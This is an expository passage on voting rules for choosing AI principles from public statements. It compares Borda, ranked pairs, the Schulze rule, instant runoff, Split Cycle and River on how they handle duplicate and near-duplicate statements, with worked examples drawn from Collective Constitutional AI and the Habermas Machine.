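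Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives a modern version of this argument. In one example, 55 per cent of voters rank *y* first, *x* second and *z* third, and the other 45 per cent rank *x* first, *z* second and *y* third. Under Borda, *x* wins. If the second group moves *z* to the bottom, *y* wins instead, although nobody has changed their order of *x* and *y*. Arrow's independence condition rules out such a change. Maskin thinks it can be justified, because voters who put *z* between *x* and *y* probably feel more strongly about the difference between them.

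Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the collective order of *x* and *y* may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many alternatives the voter ranks between them. He proves that Borda is the only rule that meets this condition and several others that nearly all familiar rules satisfy. The condition still excludes plurality. In another of his examples, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, Trump wins under plurality because Rubio takes first-place votes from Kasich. Borda would elect Kasich, whom 60 per cent of voters prefer to Trump.

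Maskin's proof of the uniqueness result treats the electorate as a continuum instead of a finite number of people. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finite electorates with more than three candidates. For exactly three, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules that meet Maskin's weaker condition and other reasonable criteria but are far from Borda. Public votes on AI principles usually have many more than three statements, so the three-candidate exception rarely applies to them.

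An open process makes it harder to infer strength of feeling from a statement's position in a ranking. Maskin's inference assumes that an outside observer can't tell the alternatives apart before seeing the rankings. Suppose a participant's enthusiasm for each of three unrelated statements is a random number between 0 and 1. The average gap between *x* and *y* is 0.5 when *z* ranks between them and 0.25 when it doesn't. But if *z* is a copy of *x* and the participant likes both almost equally, the average gap between *x* and *y* is about 0.33 whether or not *z* ranks between them, so the observer can't use the position of *z* to infer how strongly the participant feels.

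Maskin could reply that the rule is chosen before anyone submits a statement. At that point nobody knows which statements will be copies, so the alternatives are still interchangeable and the inference holds on average. This is a fair defence if copies turn up at random. In an open process, however, participants decide what to submit, and those who want F to win can put copies of F between F and H. Organisers may also be able to see which statements are copies by the time they count the votes. They would then be using an average that they know is wrong for that list.

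Maskin also assumes a fixed set of candidates and treats any candidate who isn't running as if everyone ranked them last. In the teaming example, the copy of F therefore starts at the bottom of all 100 ballots, and H leads F by 155 points to 145. When the copy enters, F's 45 supporters move it up to second place, between F and H. H falls to 110 points, and F wins with 145. Maskin's condition allows this because the number of statements between F and H has changed on those 45 ballots. The copy isn't a spoiler by his definition either, since nobody ranks it first. His theorem is therefore compatible with both teaming and crowding.

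Borda scores are easy to add up, but that is also a weaker argument for using them on a long list, since few people would rank 275 statements. Organisers could instead ask each participant to rank a random sample of 30, then add up the points. On average, each statement would get the same fraction of its full Borda score, so copies would have the same effect as in a full ranking. The link between Borda and reward-model training, in which a model learns to score answers from people's comparisons, also depends on averages like this.

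Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, accepts that adding an option ranked just below an existing one can make the existing one win, but writes that strategic use of this device is "not greatly to be feared". That may be reasonable when nominations are limited and each new candidate must be a person willing to stand. It is less reassuring when anyone can submit a sentence, and it doesn't cover near-duplicates that participants submit without any strategy. Research on strategic voting doesn't settle the matter either. Lehtinen (2007), for example, simulates strategic voting under Borda but excludes manipulation by adding an alternative. How often copies would change a real result also depends on how people rank statements that are only nearly clones.

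Borda's defence is much stronger when organisers write a short list themselves and check it for duplicates before the vote. For other cases, Dummett suggests changing the scores. He traces the problem to the assumption that every step down a ranking represents the same distance, which penalises options that are unlike the others. His two alternatives use the voters' rankings to estimate how different the options are, and vary the distance accordingly. In his examples, they often, but not always, undo the effect of the added option, and he questions whether undoing it completely would be desirable. They also make Borda harder to explain, because participants could no longer work out the points from their own ballots alone.

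## How ranked pairs, Schulze and instant runoff handle exact clones

Tideman tested 13 existing voting rules for independence of clones, and only two passed. One was instant runoff. The other declares a tie whenever the leading candidates beat one another in a circle, so it often fails to pick a single winner. Tideman designed ranked pairs to do better, and Markus Schulze proposed another clone-proof rule in 1997. Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule start from pairwise margins, while instant runoff counts first-place votes.

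When one statement beats every other head to head, ranked pairs and the Schulze rule both elect it. Choosing a winner from the margins is harder in a cycle, where every option loses to at least one other, as in the earlier example with 23 voters. Suppose 100 participants rank A ("The AI should protect users' privacy"), B ("The AI should give complete answers") and C ("The AI should keep its answers simple").

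| Invented numbers | 40 participants | 35 participants | 25 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
| 2nd | B | C | A |
| 3rd | C | A | B |

Seventy-five participants prefer B to C, a margin of 50; 65 prefer A to B, a margin of 30; and 60 prefer C to A, a margin of 20.

### Resolving a cycle

Ranked pairs gives priority to the largest majorities:

1. List the pairs of statements from the largest margin to the smallest.
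2. Go down the list and fix the order that each majority prefers, skipping any pair whose order contradicts those already fixed.
3. Elect the statement at the top of the resulting ranking.

In the example, the rule first fixes B above C and then A above B. Together these put A above C, so the rule skips the majority of 20 for C over A. The ranking is A, B, C, and A wins.

Schulze (2017), in *A New Monotonic, Clone-Independent, Reversal Symmetric, and Condorcet-Consistent Single-Winner Election Method*, defines his rule using paths. A path leads from one statement to another, either directly or through other statements, and is only as strong as the smallest margin along it. The rule has three steps:

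1. Find the strongest path from each statement to every other.
2. Count X as beating Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.
3. Elect the statement that no other statement beats.

| Strength of the strongest path | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | – | 30 | 30 |
| From B | 20 | – | 50 |
| From C | 20 | 20 | – |

The path from A to C runs through B. Its two links have margins of 30 and 50, so its strength is 30. The strongest path back is the direct one, with a strength of 20. A also beats B, with path strengths of 30 and 20, so A wins.

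The Schulze rule has been used more in practice than ranked pairs. By March 2017, Schulze counted more than 60 organisations using it, with over 700,000 eligible members in total. These organisations included the Wikimedia Foundation and Debian, a large volunteer software project. LiquidFeedback also uses it, as does the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to agree on.

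Instant runoff eliminates C, which has only 25 first places. C's votes pass to A, which then beats B by 65 to 35.

All three rules agree here, but instant runoff has weaknesses that the other two don't have. Suppose 40 participants rank P first, 35 rank R first and 25 rank Q first, and everyone who ranks P or R first ranks Q second. Q would beat P by 60 to 40 and R by 65 to 35, but instant runoff eliminates Q first. Tideman also criticises instant runoff because moving a candidate up one voter's ranking can make that candidate lose.

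### Three clones of the winner

Now replace A with three versions, A1, A2 and A3. Every participant ranks all three where A used to be, but participants disagree about which version is best:

- 34 participants rank them A1, A2, A3.
- 33 participants rank them A2, A3, A1.
- 33 participants rank them A3, A1, A2.

This creates a second cycle inside the clone group. A1 beats A2 by 34, A2 beats A3 by 34, and A3 beats A1 by 32. Each version still beats B by 30 and loses to C by 20, as A did.

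Ranked pairs fixes B above C, then A1 above A2 and A2 above A3. It skips the majority for A3 over A1 because it would contradict the last two rankings. It then fixes all three versions above B and skips the majorities for C over each version. The final ranking is A1, A2, A3, B, C.

The Schulze rule also elects A1. The strongest paths from A1 to the other two versions each have a strength of 34, and the strongest paths back have a strength of 32. The strongest path from any version of A to B or C has a strength of 30, and the strongest path back has a strength of 20, the same as when A stood alone.

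Under instant runoff, the winning version depends on the preferences of the 40 participants who rank the group first. If 16 of them rank A1 first, 13 rank A2 first and 11 rank A3 first, the rule eliminates A3 and A1 rises to 27. It then eliminates A2, and A1, the only version left, receives those votes too. A1 now has the 40 votes that A had, and it beats B once C is eliminated. A different split could elect A2 or A3, but B and C could not win. When two versions remain, the weaker has at most 20 votes, fewer than C's 25, so the rule always reduces the group to one version before it eliminates C.

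### Why margins alone are not enough

Minimax, a simpler rule that also uses pairwise margins, elects the statement whose worst defeat is smallest. With one version of A, the worst defeats are 20 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C, so A wins. With three versions, A1's worst defeat is 32, against A3, and A2's and A3's are both 34. B's is still 30, so B wins. The 65 participants who prefer A to B lose because participants disagree about how to word A.

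Two clones can't cause this failure. One of them must at least tie with the other, so its worst defeat is the same as it would have been alone. With three or more, each can lose to another. In Tideman's example, 15 of 27 voters prefer all three clones to a fourth candidate, *z*, and the other 12 rank *z* first. Minimax elects *z*, who loses to every other candidate, because *z* loses by only 3 votes while the clones lose to one another by 5, 9 and 13.

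Tideman tried restricting minimax to the smallest group of candidates that nobody outside the group beats. This fixes the 27-voter example, but he found another case in which the clones and two non-clones belong to that group and the restricted rule fails the same way. He concluded that the size of majorities among clones must not affect whether a clone or a non-clone wins.

Schulze describes his rule as a slight modification of minimax, and cites random simulations in which the two agreed almost 99 per cent of the time. That is weak evidence that minimax is safe for an open process, because random rankings rarely contain three clones in a cycle, while people who submit statements can easily produce three wordings of a popular idea. But they can't easily make participants rank those wordings in a cycle, so minimax is harder to exploit deliberately than plurality or Borda.

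### Why the three rules are clone-proof

Instant runoff has the shortest proof. When the rule eliminates a clone and others remain, every ballot with that clone on top has another clone next, so the votes stay in the group and no outsider's total changes. An outsider eliminated while several clones remain has fewer votes than each clone, and therefore fewer than the group as a whole, so it would also have been eliminated if the group had only one member. By the time one clone remains, the rule has eliminated the same outsiders as it would have without the extra clones, and the last clone has the votes a single version would have had.

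Under the Schulze rule, extra clones can't strengthen any path between two statements outside the clone group. Suppose the strongest path between them enters the group, passes through several clones and comes out again. Clones have identical margins against every outsider, so the path could leave from the first clone it reached. This shorter path has links of the same strength outside the group and none inside it, so it is at least as strong.

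The same shortcut works for a path that starts or ends at a clone. All clones have equally strong paths to any given outsider, and equally strong paths from it, so an outsider that beats one clone beats them all. If no outsider beats the clones, at least one clone must win, because Schulze proved that beating, as the rule defines it, is transitive, which means that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. The clones therefore can't beat one another in a circle, as they can when candidates are compared by direct margins.

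Tideman shows that under ranked pairs, no option outside a set of clones can end up between two of them in the final ranking. His proof uses the priority the rule gives to large majorities. When two rankings differ, the rule favours the one that agrees with the largest majority among the pairs they order differently.

Suppose a ranking places clone *c* above clone *d*, with one or more outsiders between them. Of these outsiders, consider the one with the largest margin of victory or defeat against the clones.

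- If the clones beat that outsider, move *d* up so that it is just below *c*.
- If that outsider beats the clones, move *c* down so that it is just above *d*.

The new ranking differs from the old one only in how it orders the moved clone relative to the outsiders in between. Of these pairs, it agrees with the majority on the one with the largest margin, so ranked pairs would have chosen it instead. The clones must therefore form an unbroken block in the final ranking. The block's position depends only on margins that every clone shares, and the majorities among the clones affect only their order within the block.

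### Ties and the repair of ranked pairs

The proof for ranked pairs assumes that no pair of statements ties, and that no two margins are equal unless they involve the same statements or their clones. Tideman's original rule processed equal margins in every possible order and counted any statement that won under at least one order as a tied winner. Tideman conjectured in 1987 that this version was also independent of clones.

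Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates, *a*, *b*, *b′*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *f*, where *b* and *b′* are clones. Ten pairs of candidates have a margin of 3, and the rest have a margin of 1.

Candidate *a* loses head to head only to *f*, by 3, and to *c*, by 1. To win, *a* needs the rule to fix two chains before it reaches those defeats:

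- The chain *a*, *d*, *e*, *b′*, *f* puts *f* below *a*. Each candidate in it beats the next by 3.
- The chain *a*, *b*, *c* puts *c* below *a*. Each candidate in it beats the next by 1.

The first chain requires *d* above *e* and a version of *b* below *e*. Whenever *d* is above *e*, *c* is above both. The second chain requires a version of *b* above *c*. One candidate can't be both above *c* and below *e*, but two clones can take one position each if the tie-breaking order treats them differently. So *a* can win with *b′* on the ballot but not without it. Removing a clone therefore changes the result for a candidate outside the clone set, which the criterion forbids.

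Zavist and Tideman's repair uses one voter's ranking to break every tie. Within each pair, the candidate whom that voter prefers comes first. The rule then orders tied pairs by the voter's ranking of their first members or, if those are the same, of their second members. If a pair has a margin of zero, the voter's preference decides it. Like everyone else, this voter ranks the clones together, so the tie-breaking order can't separate them. Zavist and Tideman prove that the repaired rule is independent of clones in every case.

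They describe the flaw as affecting only a small set of cases. Equal margins are rare in an election with a few candidates and millions of voters, but they are unavoidable on a long list of statements. If 1,002 participants ranked 275 statements, every margin would be an even number from 0 to 1,002, which allows 502 different sizes. The 37,675 pairs of statements would average 75 per size. Most of these ties would make no difference, but organisers would need to choose a tie-breaking method before counting.

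The original method would also take too long on a list with many ties. According to *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025), ranked pairs is NP-hard without a fixed tie-breaking order, but a computer can solve it efficiently with one. The Schulze rule doesn't need a tie-breaking order to find its set of winners. Once the margins are known, its number of steps grows with the cube of the number of statements. For 275 statements, that is about 21 million steps, which an ordinary computer can finish quickly.

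### Split Cycle and River

Holliday and Pacuit (2020) propose Split Cycle, a clone-proof rule that is easier to state than ranked pairs or the Schulze rule. It finds the smallest majority in every cycle and discards all of these majorities at once. Any statement that no remaining majority defeats is a winner. In the example with three statements, this removes C's majority over A, and A wins. With three versions of A, it also removes A3's majority over A1, and A1 wins. Holliday and Pacuit emphasise that Split Cycle also guards against some spoilers that are not clones. Split Cycle produces more ties, because its winners always include those of ranked pairs and the Schulze rule and may include others.

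River is a newer, simplified variation of ranked pairs. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) proves that it is independent of clones and that adding a statement that everyone ranks below some existing one never changes the result. The second guarantee would cover the clumsy copy of F that changed the Borda winner, even if some participants ranked other statements between F and the copy. River also avoids the computing problem of the original ranked pairs. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) gives an efficient way to find every statement that could win under some tie-breaking order. River has been used much less in real votes than the Schulze rule.

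### Which wording wins

Independence of clones allows any wording of a winning principle to win, while composition consistency requires the winner to be the wording that would win a separate contest among the clones. With two wordings, that contest is a simple majority vote. Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is also independent of clones, but that most of the well-known clone-proof rules are not composition consistent.

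Instant runoff chose the less popular of the two fairness statements in the twelve-participant example, and it can make the same mistake when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 of 100 participants rank two wordings of a principle at the top, with 31 preferring the first wording and 29 the second. The other 40 rank another statement first and prefer the second wording to the first. Instant runoff eliminates the second wording, which has only 29 first places, and the first then wins by 60 to 40, even though 69 participants prefer the second. Instant runoff never counts the preference of the other 40 between the two wordings, although the result applies to them too.

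The Schulze rule would elect the second wording in that case, because it beats both alternatives head to head. Its problem arises when the winning group is part of a cycle. Suppose the first example had only two versions of A, and 60 participants preferred A1 to A2. A1's direct margin over A2 would be 20. But A2 would also have a path to A1 through B and C, with margins of 30, 50 and 20, so the path's strength would be 20 as well. The two versions would therefore tie, despite the clear majority for A1. If 61 participants preferred A1, its margin would be 22 and it would win.

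In general, when two clones are in the winning group, the Schulze rule follows the majority between them only if that majority is larger than the strength of any path that leaves the group and returns to it. Berker and colleagues use a 15-voter example of this kind to show that the Schulze rule and Split Cycle fail composition consistency. Eight voters prefer *b* to its clone *c* and seven prefer *c*, but both rules declare *b* and *c* joint winners.

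Ranked pairs does better, provided that one voter's ranking breaks the ties. Berker and colleagues prove that this version is composition-consistent whichever voter the organisers choose. It would elect A1 in the 60–40 case, but it doesn't treat all voters equally. Berker and colleagues also examine a version that repeats the count with each voter as tie-breaker and accepts every winner. That treats voters equally and is still independent of clones, but it isn't composition-consistent.

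| | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent | Treats all participants alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | No | Yes |
| Split Cycle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, trying every tie-breaking order | No | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, one participant breaks ties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs, each participant breaks ties in turn | Yes | No | Yes |

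For a public vote, letting one participant's ranking break ties seems a minor drawback. Organisers could draw that participant by lot, and the ranking would matter only where margins were exactly equal. Berker and colleagues note that choosing the tie-breaker at random fails a version of composition consistency for rules that involve chance. But everyone would have the same chance of being chosen, and the majority would decide between two wordings unless they tied.

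Organisers could also enforce composition consistency directly. Berker and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds all the clone groups in a set of rankings, runs a chosen rule on the groups, then runs it again inside the winning group. It works for any rule that treats all candidates alike, including plurality.

Tideman had considered a similar idea in 1987, in which organisers look for clones, eliminate all but one from each group and then apply any rule they like. He accepted that this would satisfy the criterion but found it incoherent. Whether two candidates are clones can depend on a single ballot, so a tiny change in the votes could change the procedure used for the count. This is a strong objection for a vote with a thousand participants, where one unusual ranking could remove the protection. Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule don't search for clones, so a single ballot can't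 change their procedure in this way, although their guarantees also depend on every participant ranking the clones together.

Berker and colleagues argue that composition consistency also helps people see that a rule is safe from vote splitting, because the rule works in separate stages. They suggest that doubt about this safety may be one reason major US parties still hold primaries before the few elections that use instant runoff. Running several candidates wouldn't reduce the party's chance of winning, but candidates and voters may not believe it. Similarly, a participant who thinks of a better wording for a popular principle may not submit it if they wrongly fear splitting the vote.

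### What agree/disagree votes can't supply

Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule need a margin for every pair of statements. The 275 statements in Collective Constitutional AI form 275 × 274 ÷ 2 = 37,675 pairs. A participant who votes on 38 statements votes on both statements in 703 pairs. If Polis had spread its statements evenly, about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both statements in each pair. If all 1,127 submissions had been on the list, there would have been 634,501 pairs, and only about one participant would have voted on both statements in each.

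Nineteen people are too few to distinguish a 60–40 majority from a tie, because the 95 per cent margin of error on a percentage from a sample of that size is about 22 points. The real votes were also uneven. "The AI should not make me repeat myself" received 57 votes, and two statements with that many votes each would have had only about three voters in common if Polis had chosen those voters independently.

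Most of these people wouldn't have revealed a preference anyway. Agreeing with one statement and disagreeing with another ranks the first above the second, but agreeing with both doesn't rank them. Suppose 85 per cent of participants agree with each of two statements, and the answers to the two are unrelated. Only about a quarter of those who see both will agree with exactly one, which leaves about five of the 19. At 95 per cent agreement, about two remain. Votes therefore reveal the fewest preferences between the most popular statements, which are the most likely candidates for the constitution. They reveal even fewer between two wordings of one idea, because people tend to give both the same answer.

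More votes would not solve this. Suppose every participant voted on every statement, and organisers counted an "Agree" as ranking a statement above any that the participant did not agree with. Participants who agreed with both A and B, or with neither, would not affect the margin between them, so the margin of A over B would be the number of "Agree" votes for A minus the number for B. Such margins can't form a cycle, so ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and minimax would all elect the statement with the most "Agree" votes, which organisers could find by counting those votes. Treating "Pass / Unsure" as a middle level would add some information, but it still would not order two statements to which a participant gave the same answer.

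Standard software could also mishandle missing votes. On the ballots that Schulze describes, a voter is assumed to prefer every ranked alternative to every unranked one. This is reasonable in an election where voters can see every name. In Collective Constitutional AI, the average participant did not vote on 237 of the 275 statements, so this convention would rank most of the list last for that participant. Statements that Polis showed more often would gain an advantage regardless of what people thought of them. Organisers would instead have to leave out any comparison involving a statement the participant had not voted on.

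Doing so creates another difficulty, because the clone proofs rely on clones having identical margins against each outside statement. If different people judge each clone, the margins will differ by chance, so exact clones in the population can become near-clones in sparse data. Suppose 60 per cent of the public prefers each of two clones to C, and a separate random sample of 19 people compares each clone with C. There is about a 30 per cent chance that one clone will appear to beat C while the other appears to lose to it.

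### Rankings on a shortlist

Organisers could get usable margins by reducing the number of statements and asking participants to rank them. A list of 20 statements has only 190 pairs. The table shows how many of 1,002 participants would compare each pair under different ballots, if the organisers spread the pairs evenly.

| Ballot | Statements on the list | Participants per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 38 agree/disagree votes | 275 | 19, many of whom give no order |
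| 38 choices between two statements | 275 | 1 |
| 38 choices between two statements | 20 | 200 |
| Ranking of 8 statements drawn at random | 20 | 148 |
| Ranking of all 20 statements | 20 | 1,002 |

Asking people to choose between two statements doesn't help much on the full list, because each answer covers only one pair. On the shortlist, the same number of questions gives each pair about 200 answers and a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Ranking eight statements raises the margin to about 8 points but may take less time than 38 separate choices. Either ballot would be about as much work as voting in Collective Constitutional AI, though choosing between two good principles can take more thought than agreeing with both.

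A short ranking ballot would be especially useful for choosing a wording. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand, sometimes writing a new sentence that combined them, but they could have asked participants to compare the versions instead. The ten statements on objectivity or lack of bias form 45 pairs, so five choices from each participant would have produced about 111 answers per pair. Participants could then have chosen between, for example, "fair" and "fair and impartial", although organisers would still have had to decide which statements belonged together.

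Clone-proof rules can't protect statements that don't reach the shortlist. If organisers choose the 20 statements with the most "Agree" votes, the ten on objectivity could take half the places before anyone ranks them. The rules also prevent clones from affecting only the choice of winner, not the rest of the ranking. Ranked pairs put A1, A2 and A3 in the top three places in the example, so a constitution made from the top three would contain one principle in three wordings.

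The proofs apply directly only to the last ballot in the table, because on that ballot every participant compares every pair. Ranking 20 statements is demanding, and participants may order the middle of the list carelessly. With random subsets or separate choices, participants do less work, but clones no longer have exactly equal margins in the data.

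## What happens when statements are only nearly clones

The proofs that ranked pairs, the Schulze rule and instant runoff are independent of clones assume that every participant ranks the clones next to each other. In a vote with a thousand participants, someone almost certainly won't. Whether these rules still protect against duplicates depends on how many participants separate the pair, which statements they put in between, and how close the vote is.

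### Two measures of closeness

Delemazure measures how far two statements are from being clones in two ways:

- α (alpha) is the share of participants who don't rank the two statements next to each other.
- β (beta) is the average number of statements that participants rank between the two. It equals the average number of swaps of neighbouring statements that each participant would have to make to bring the pair together.

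Both are zero for exact clones. With more than three statements on the ballot, they can disagree about which of two pairs is closer.

| Invented numbers | 7 participants | 2 participants | 1 participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Fair and impartial | Fair | Fair |
| 2nd | Fair | Fair and impartial | Truth |
| 3rd | Truth | Truth | Accessibility |
| 4th | Accessibility | Accessibility | Marginalized communities |
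| 5th | Marginalized communities | Marginalized communities | Fair and impartial |

One of the ten participants separates the two fairness statements, so α for that pair is 0.1. But that participant dislikes the word "impartial" enough to put three statements between them, so β is 0.3. Two participants separate "Fair" from "Truth", each by one statement, so α and β are both 0.2 for that pair. The two fairness statements are therefore closer to being clones than "Fair" and "Truth" when measured by α, but further from it when measured by β.

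Whether a value of α or β is low depends on the length of the list. On a list of *m* statements, the average pair is adjacent on 2/*m* of the ballots, so the average α is always 1 − 2/*m*. Delemazure shows that the average β is (*m* − 2)/3. With four statements, at least one pair must have an α of 0.5 or less, regardless of content. With 20 statements, the average α is 0.9 and the average β is 6. An α of 0.2 is therefore much stronger evidence of similarity on a list of 20 than on a list of four.

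Careless participants affect β more than α. If 5 per cent of participants rank 20 statements at random and everyone else ranks two paraphrases next to each other, the pair's α is 0.045 but its β is 0.3.

### One dissenter is enough

The obvious way to extend Tideman's criterion is to apply it to near-clones as well, so that deleting either statement of a near-clone pair must leave the result unchanged. Delemazure proves that this is impossible for any rule that follows the majority when only two statements remain, however small α is. With 1,001 participants, his example looks like this:

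| | 500 participants | 500 participants | 1 participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | *a* | *c* | *a* |
| 2nd | *b* | *b* | *c* |
| 3rd | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Statements *b* and *c* are exact clones. Only the last participant separates *a* from *b*, so the α of that pair is 1/1,001. Whichever statement wins, deleting it breaks the requirement:

- If *a* wins and someone deletes it, its near-clone *b* should win. But *c* beats *b* by 501 to 500.
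- If *b* wins and someone deletes it, its clone *c* should win. But *a* beats *c* by 501 to 500.
- If *c* wins and someone deletes it, its clone *b* should win. But *a* beats *b* by 501 to 500.

With *k* participants in each large group instead of 500, α is 1/(2*k* + 1), which can be as small as one likes.

The natural winner here is *a*, which beats both other statements. The rule then fails only because *b* doesn't win when *a* is removed. Delemazure accepts that requiring this may be too strict, since the participants who separate a pair may rank the winner first and its near-clone last.

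### Deleting the right one

Under the requirement above, it must not matter which of two near-duplicates a moderator deletes before the vote. Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement, that the moderator could delete at least one of the two without changing the result. This rules out cases in which either statement would win alone but both lose together. This weaker requirement helps the moderator little, because which statement is safe to delete depends on votes that nobody has cast yet.

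The weaker requirement also allows some vote-splitting. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (Pierczyński and Szufa, 2024) describes an invented presidential election in which Alice and Adam belong to one party and Bob to another.

| | 46% of voters | 5% of voters | 43% of voters | 6% of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Adam | Alice | Bob | Bob |
| 2nd | Alice | Bob | Alice | Adam |
| 3rd | Bob | Adam | Adam | Alice |

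Only 5 per cent of voters rank Bob between Alice and Adam. If Adam didn't run, Alice would beat Bob by 51 to 49. When both Alice and Adam run, instant runoff eliminates Alice first, and Bob beats Adam by 54 to 46. Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule also elect Bob. Adam has spoiled the election for his own party under all three rules, even though they are clone-proof. The result still meets the weaker requirement, because Bob would also win if Alice withdrew.

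With four or more statements, all three rules can fail the weaker requirement too, again for any α above zero. This is Delemazure's example for ranked pairs with 1,002 participants, the reported sample size in Collective Constitutional AI:

| Participants | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 495 | *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 488 | *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* |
| 10 | *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* |
| 4 | *d*, *c*, *a*, *b* |
| 3 | *c*, *a*, *d*, *b* |
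| 2 | *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* |

Only 13 participants separate *a* from *b*, so α is about 0.013. Ranked pairs elects *a*, but deleting either *a* or *b* makes a statement outside the pair win. Without *a*, the winner is *d*, and without *b*, it is *c*.

Exact clones would have the same margins against *c*. But ten participants rank *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, which puts the two margins 20 apart, so *b* beats *c* by 12 while *a* loses to *c* by 8. Ranked pairs fixes *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, then skips the majority for *c* over *a*. Without *b*, that majority stands and *a* loses to *c*. Without *a*, *b* loses to *d* by 2, although *a* would have beaten *d* by 4. The Schulze rule and Split Cycle elect the same winners as ranked pairs in all three cases.

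Delemazure's example for instant runoff needs only four dissenters out of 1,005 participants. With the near-clones *a* and *b* both on the ballot, *a* has 252 first places, *b* 252, *c* 251 and *d* 250. The rule eliminates *d*, and *a* eventually wins. All four dissenters rank one of the near-clones first and *d* second, so deleting either near-clone moves two of their votes to *d*, which then has 252. The rule eliminates *c* instead, and *d* wins by 503 to 502. This is teaming, because the pair wins only when both statements are present.

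Nobody knows whether any sensible rule for rankings can meet even the weaker requirement with four or more statements. Delemazure leaves the question open.

### When near-clones are harmless

Under a clone-proof rule, near-clones can cause trouble only if the dissenters' votes change the result, either with both statements on the ballot or with only one. The participants who don't separate the pair treat the two statements as exact clones, so if they were the only voters, deleting one statement would be harmless. If adding the dissenters changes neither result, the deletion is harmless in the full vote too. In the 1,002-participant example, the 13 dissenters do change the result, because without them *d* would beat every other statement head to head.

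Leaving out the dissenters changes each margin by at most the number of dissenters. With a thousand participants and an α of 0.01, no margin moves by more than ten, so only close results could change. With an α of 0.2, margins can move by as much as 200, so results that aren't close could change too.

Ranked pairs and the Schulze rule also meet the weaker requirement whenever there is a Condorcet winner, a statement that beats every other head to head. At most one of two near-clones can be the Condorcet winner, and it still wins if the other is deleted. Delemazure extends this to cases in which three statements form a cycle and each beat every statement outside the cycle, provided that no pair ties. He cites research suggesting that most elections have a Condorcet winner and that the rest rarely have larger cycles. This is encouraging for a shortlist, but political elections have far fewer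 options than the 275 statements in Collective Constitutional AI. The result doesn't cover instant runoff, which can eliminate a Condorcet winner early.

Holliday and Pacuit propose a requirement that doesn't mention clones, so a single dissenter can't make it inapplicable. If *a* wins without *b* on the ballot, and a majority prefers *a* to *b*, then *a* must still be among the winners after *b* is added. Split Cycle meets this requirement, but ranked pairs and the Schulze rule do not. Suppose "The AI should be fair" wins, and someone adds a paraphrase that most participants like less. Under Split Cycle, the original remains a winner, however many participants rank other statements between the two. The requirement doesn't protect a winner when a majority prefers the added option, so it wouldn't have protected Alice, because voters prefer Adam to her by 52 to 48.

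### Groups chosen before the vote

Pierczyński and Szufa solve Alice's problem with voting rules that take into account which candidates are allies. Their versions of plurality and minimax score each candidate only against opponents from outside the alliance. Under plurality, the score is the share of voters who rank no opponent above the candidate. Alice scores 51 per cent, Bob 49 and Adam 46, so Alice's party wins. One version of the rule then elects Alice, the only candidate with a score above 50 per cent, and another elects Adam, who has more first-place votes than she does.

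They prove that under these rules a candidate can never make their own alliance lose by entering. An alliance also can't gain by adding a candidate whom every voter ranks the same way as an existing member against all opponents. Dissenters can't remove the protection against vote-splitting, because the alliances don't depend on the rankings.

For principles, the organisers would have to decide which statements are allies, for example whether discouraging self-harm belongs with avoiding harm in general. An overly broad group would have an unfair advantage, because its result depends on its best-scoring member and its members don't compete with one another for that score.

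The election also shows a danger in choosing the best wording first and then entering it in the main vote. Adam would win a party primary open to all voters and then lose to Bob. With exact clones and a pairwise rule such as minimax, the choice of wording wouldn't affect the group's chances, since clones do equally well against every outsider.

Pierczyński and Szufa simulated elections with 101 voters and ten candidates in two alliances, placing everyone at random in a two-dimensional space of opinions. They counted how often an alliance lost after nominating its primary winner but would have won with another of its candidates.

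| | Minimax | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes in each primary | 1.6% | 14.5% |
| Only the alliance's supporters vote in its primary | 17.7% | 37.5% |

If organisers do hold a separate vote on the wording of a principle, these figures are a reason to include participants who oppose it.

### The Habermas Machine

Delemazure's data on statements come from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. A round works as follows:

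1. Each member of a group, usually of five, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the Schulze rule picks one. The machine repeats this step to produce several statements.
3. The members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze rule picks a winner.
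4. The members criticise the winner, the machine drafts revised statements, and the members rank those.

Near-duplicates are expected because all the drafts draw on the same few opinions. Tessler and colleagues chose a clone-proof rule so that "very similar" drafts would not split the vote, but the theorems guarantee this only for drafts that every member ranks next to each other.

The machine's results depend a good deal on the choice of rule. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated vote in step 2 did more than any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed strongly. They also report that the only safeguard for variety was preventing the model from suggesting exactly the same draft more than once. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system that also uses the Schulze rule, in which AI agents representing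 the participants write the drafts and then rank them.

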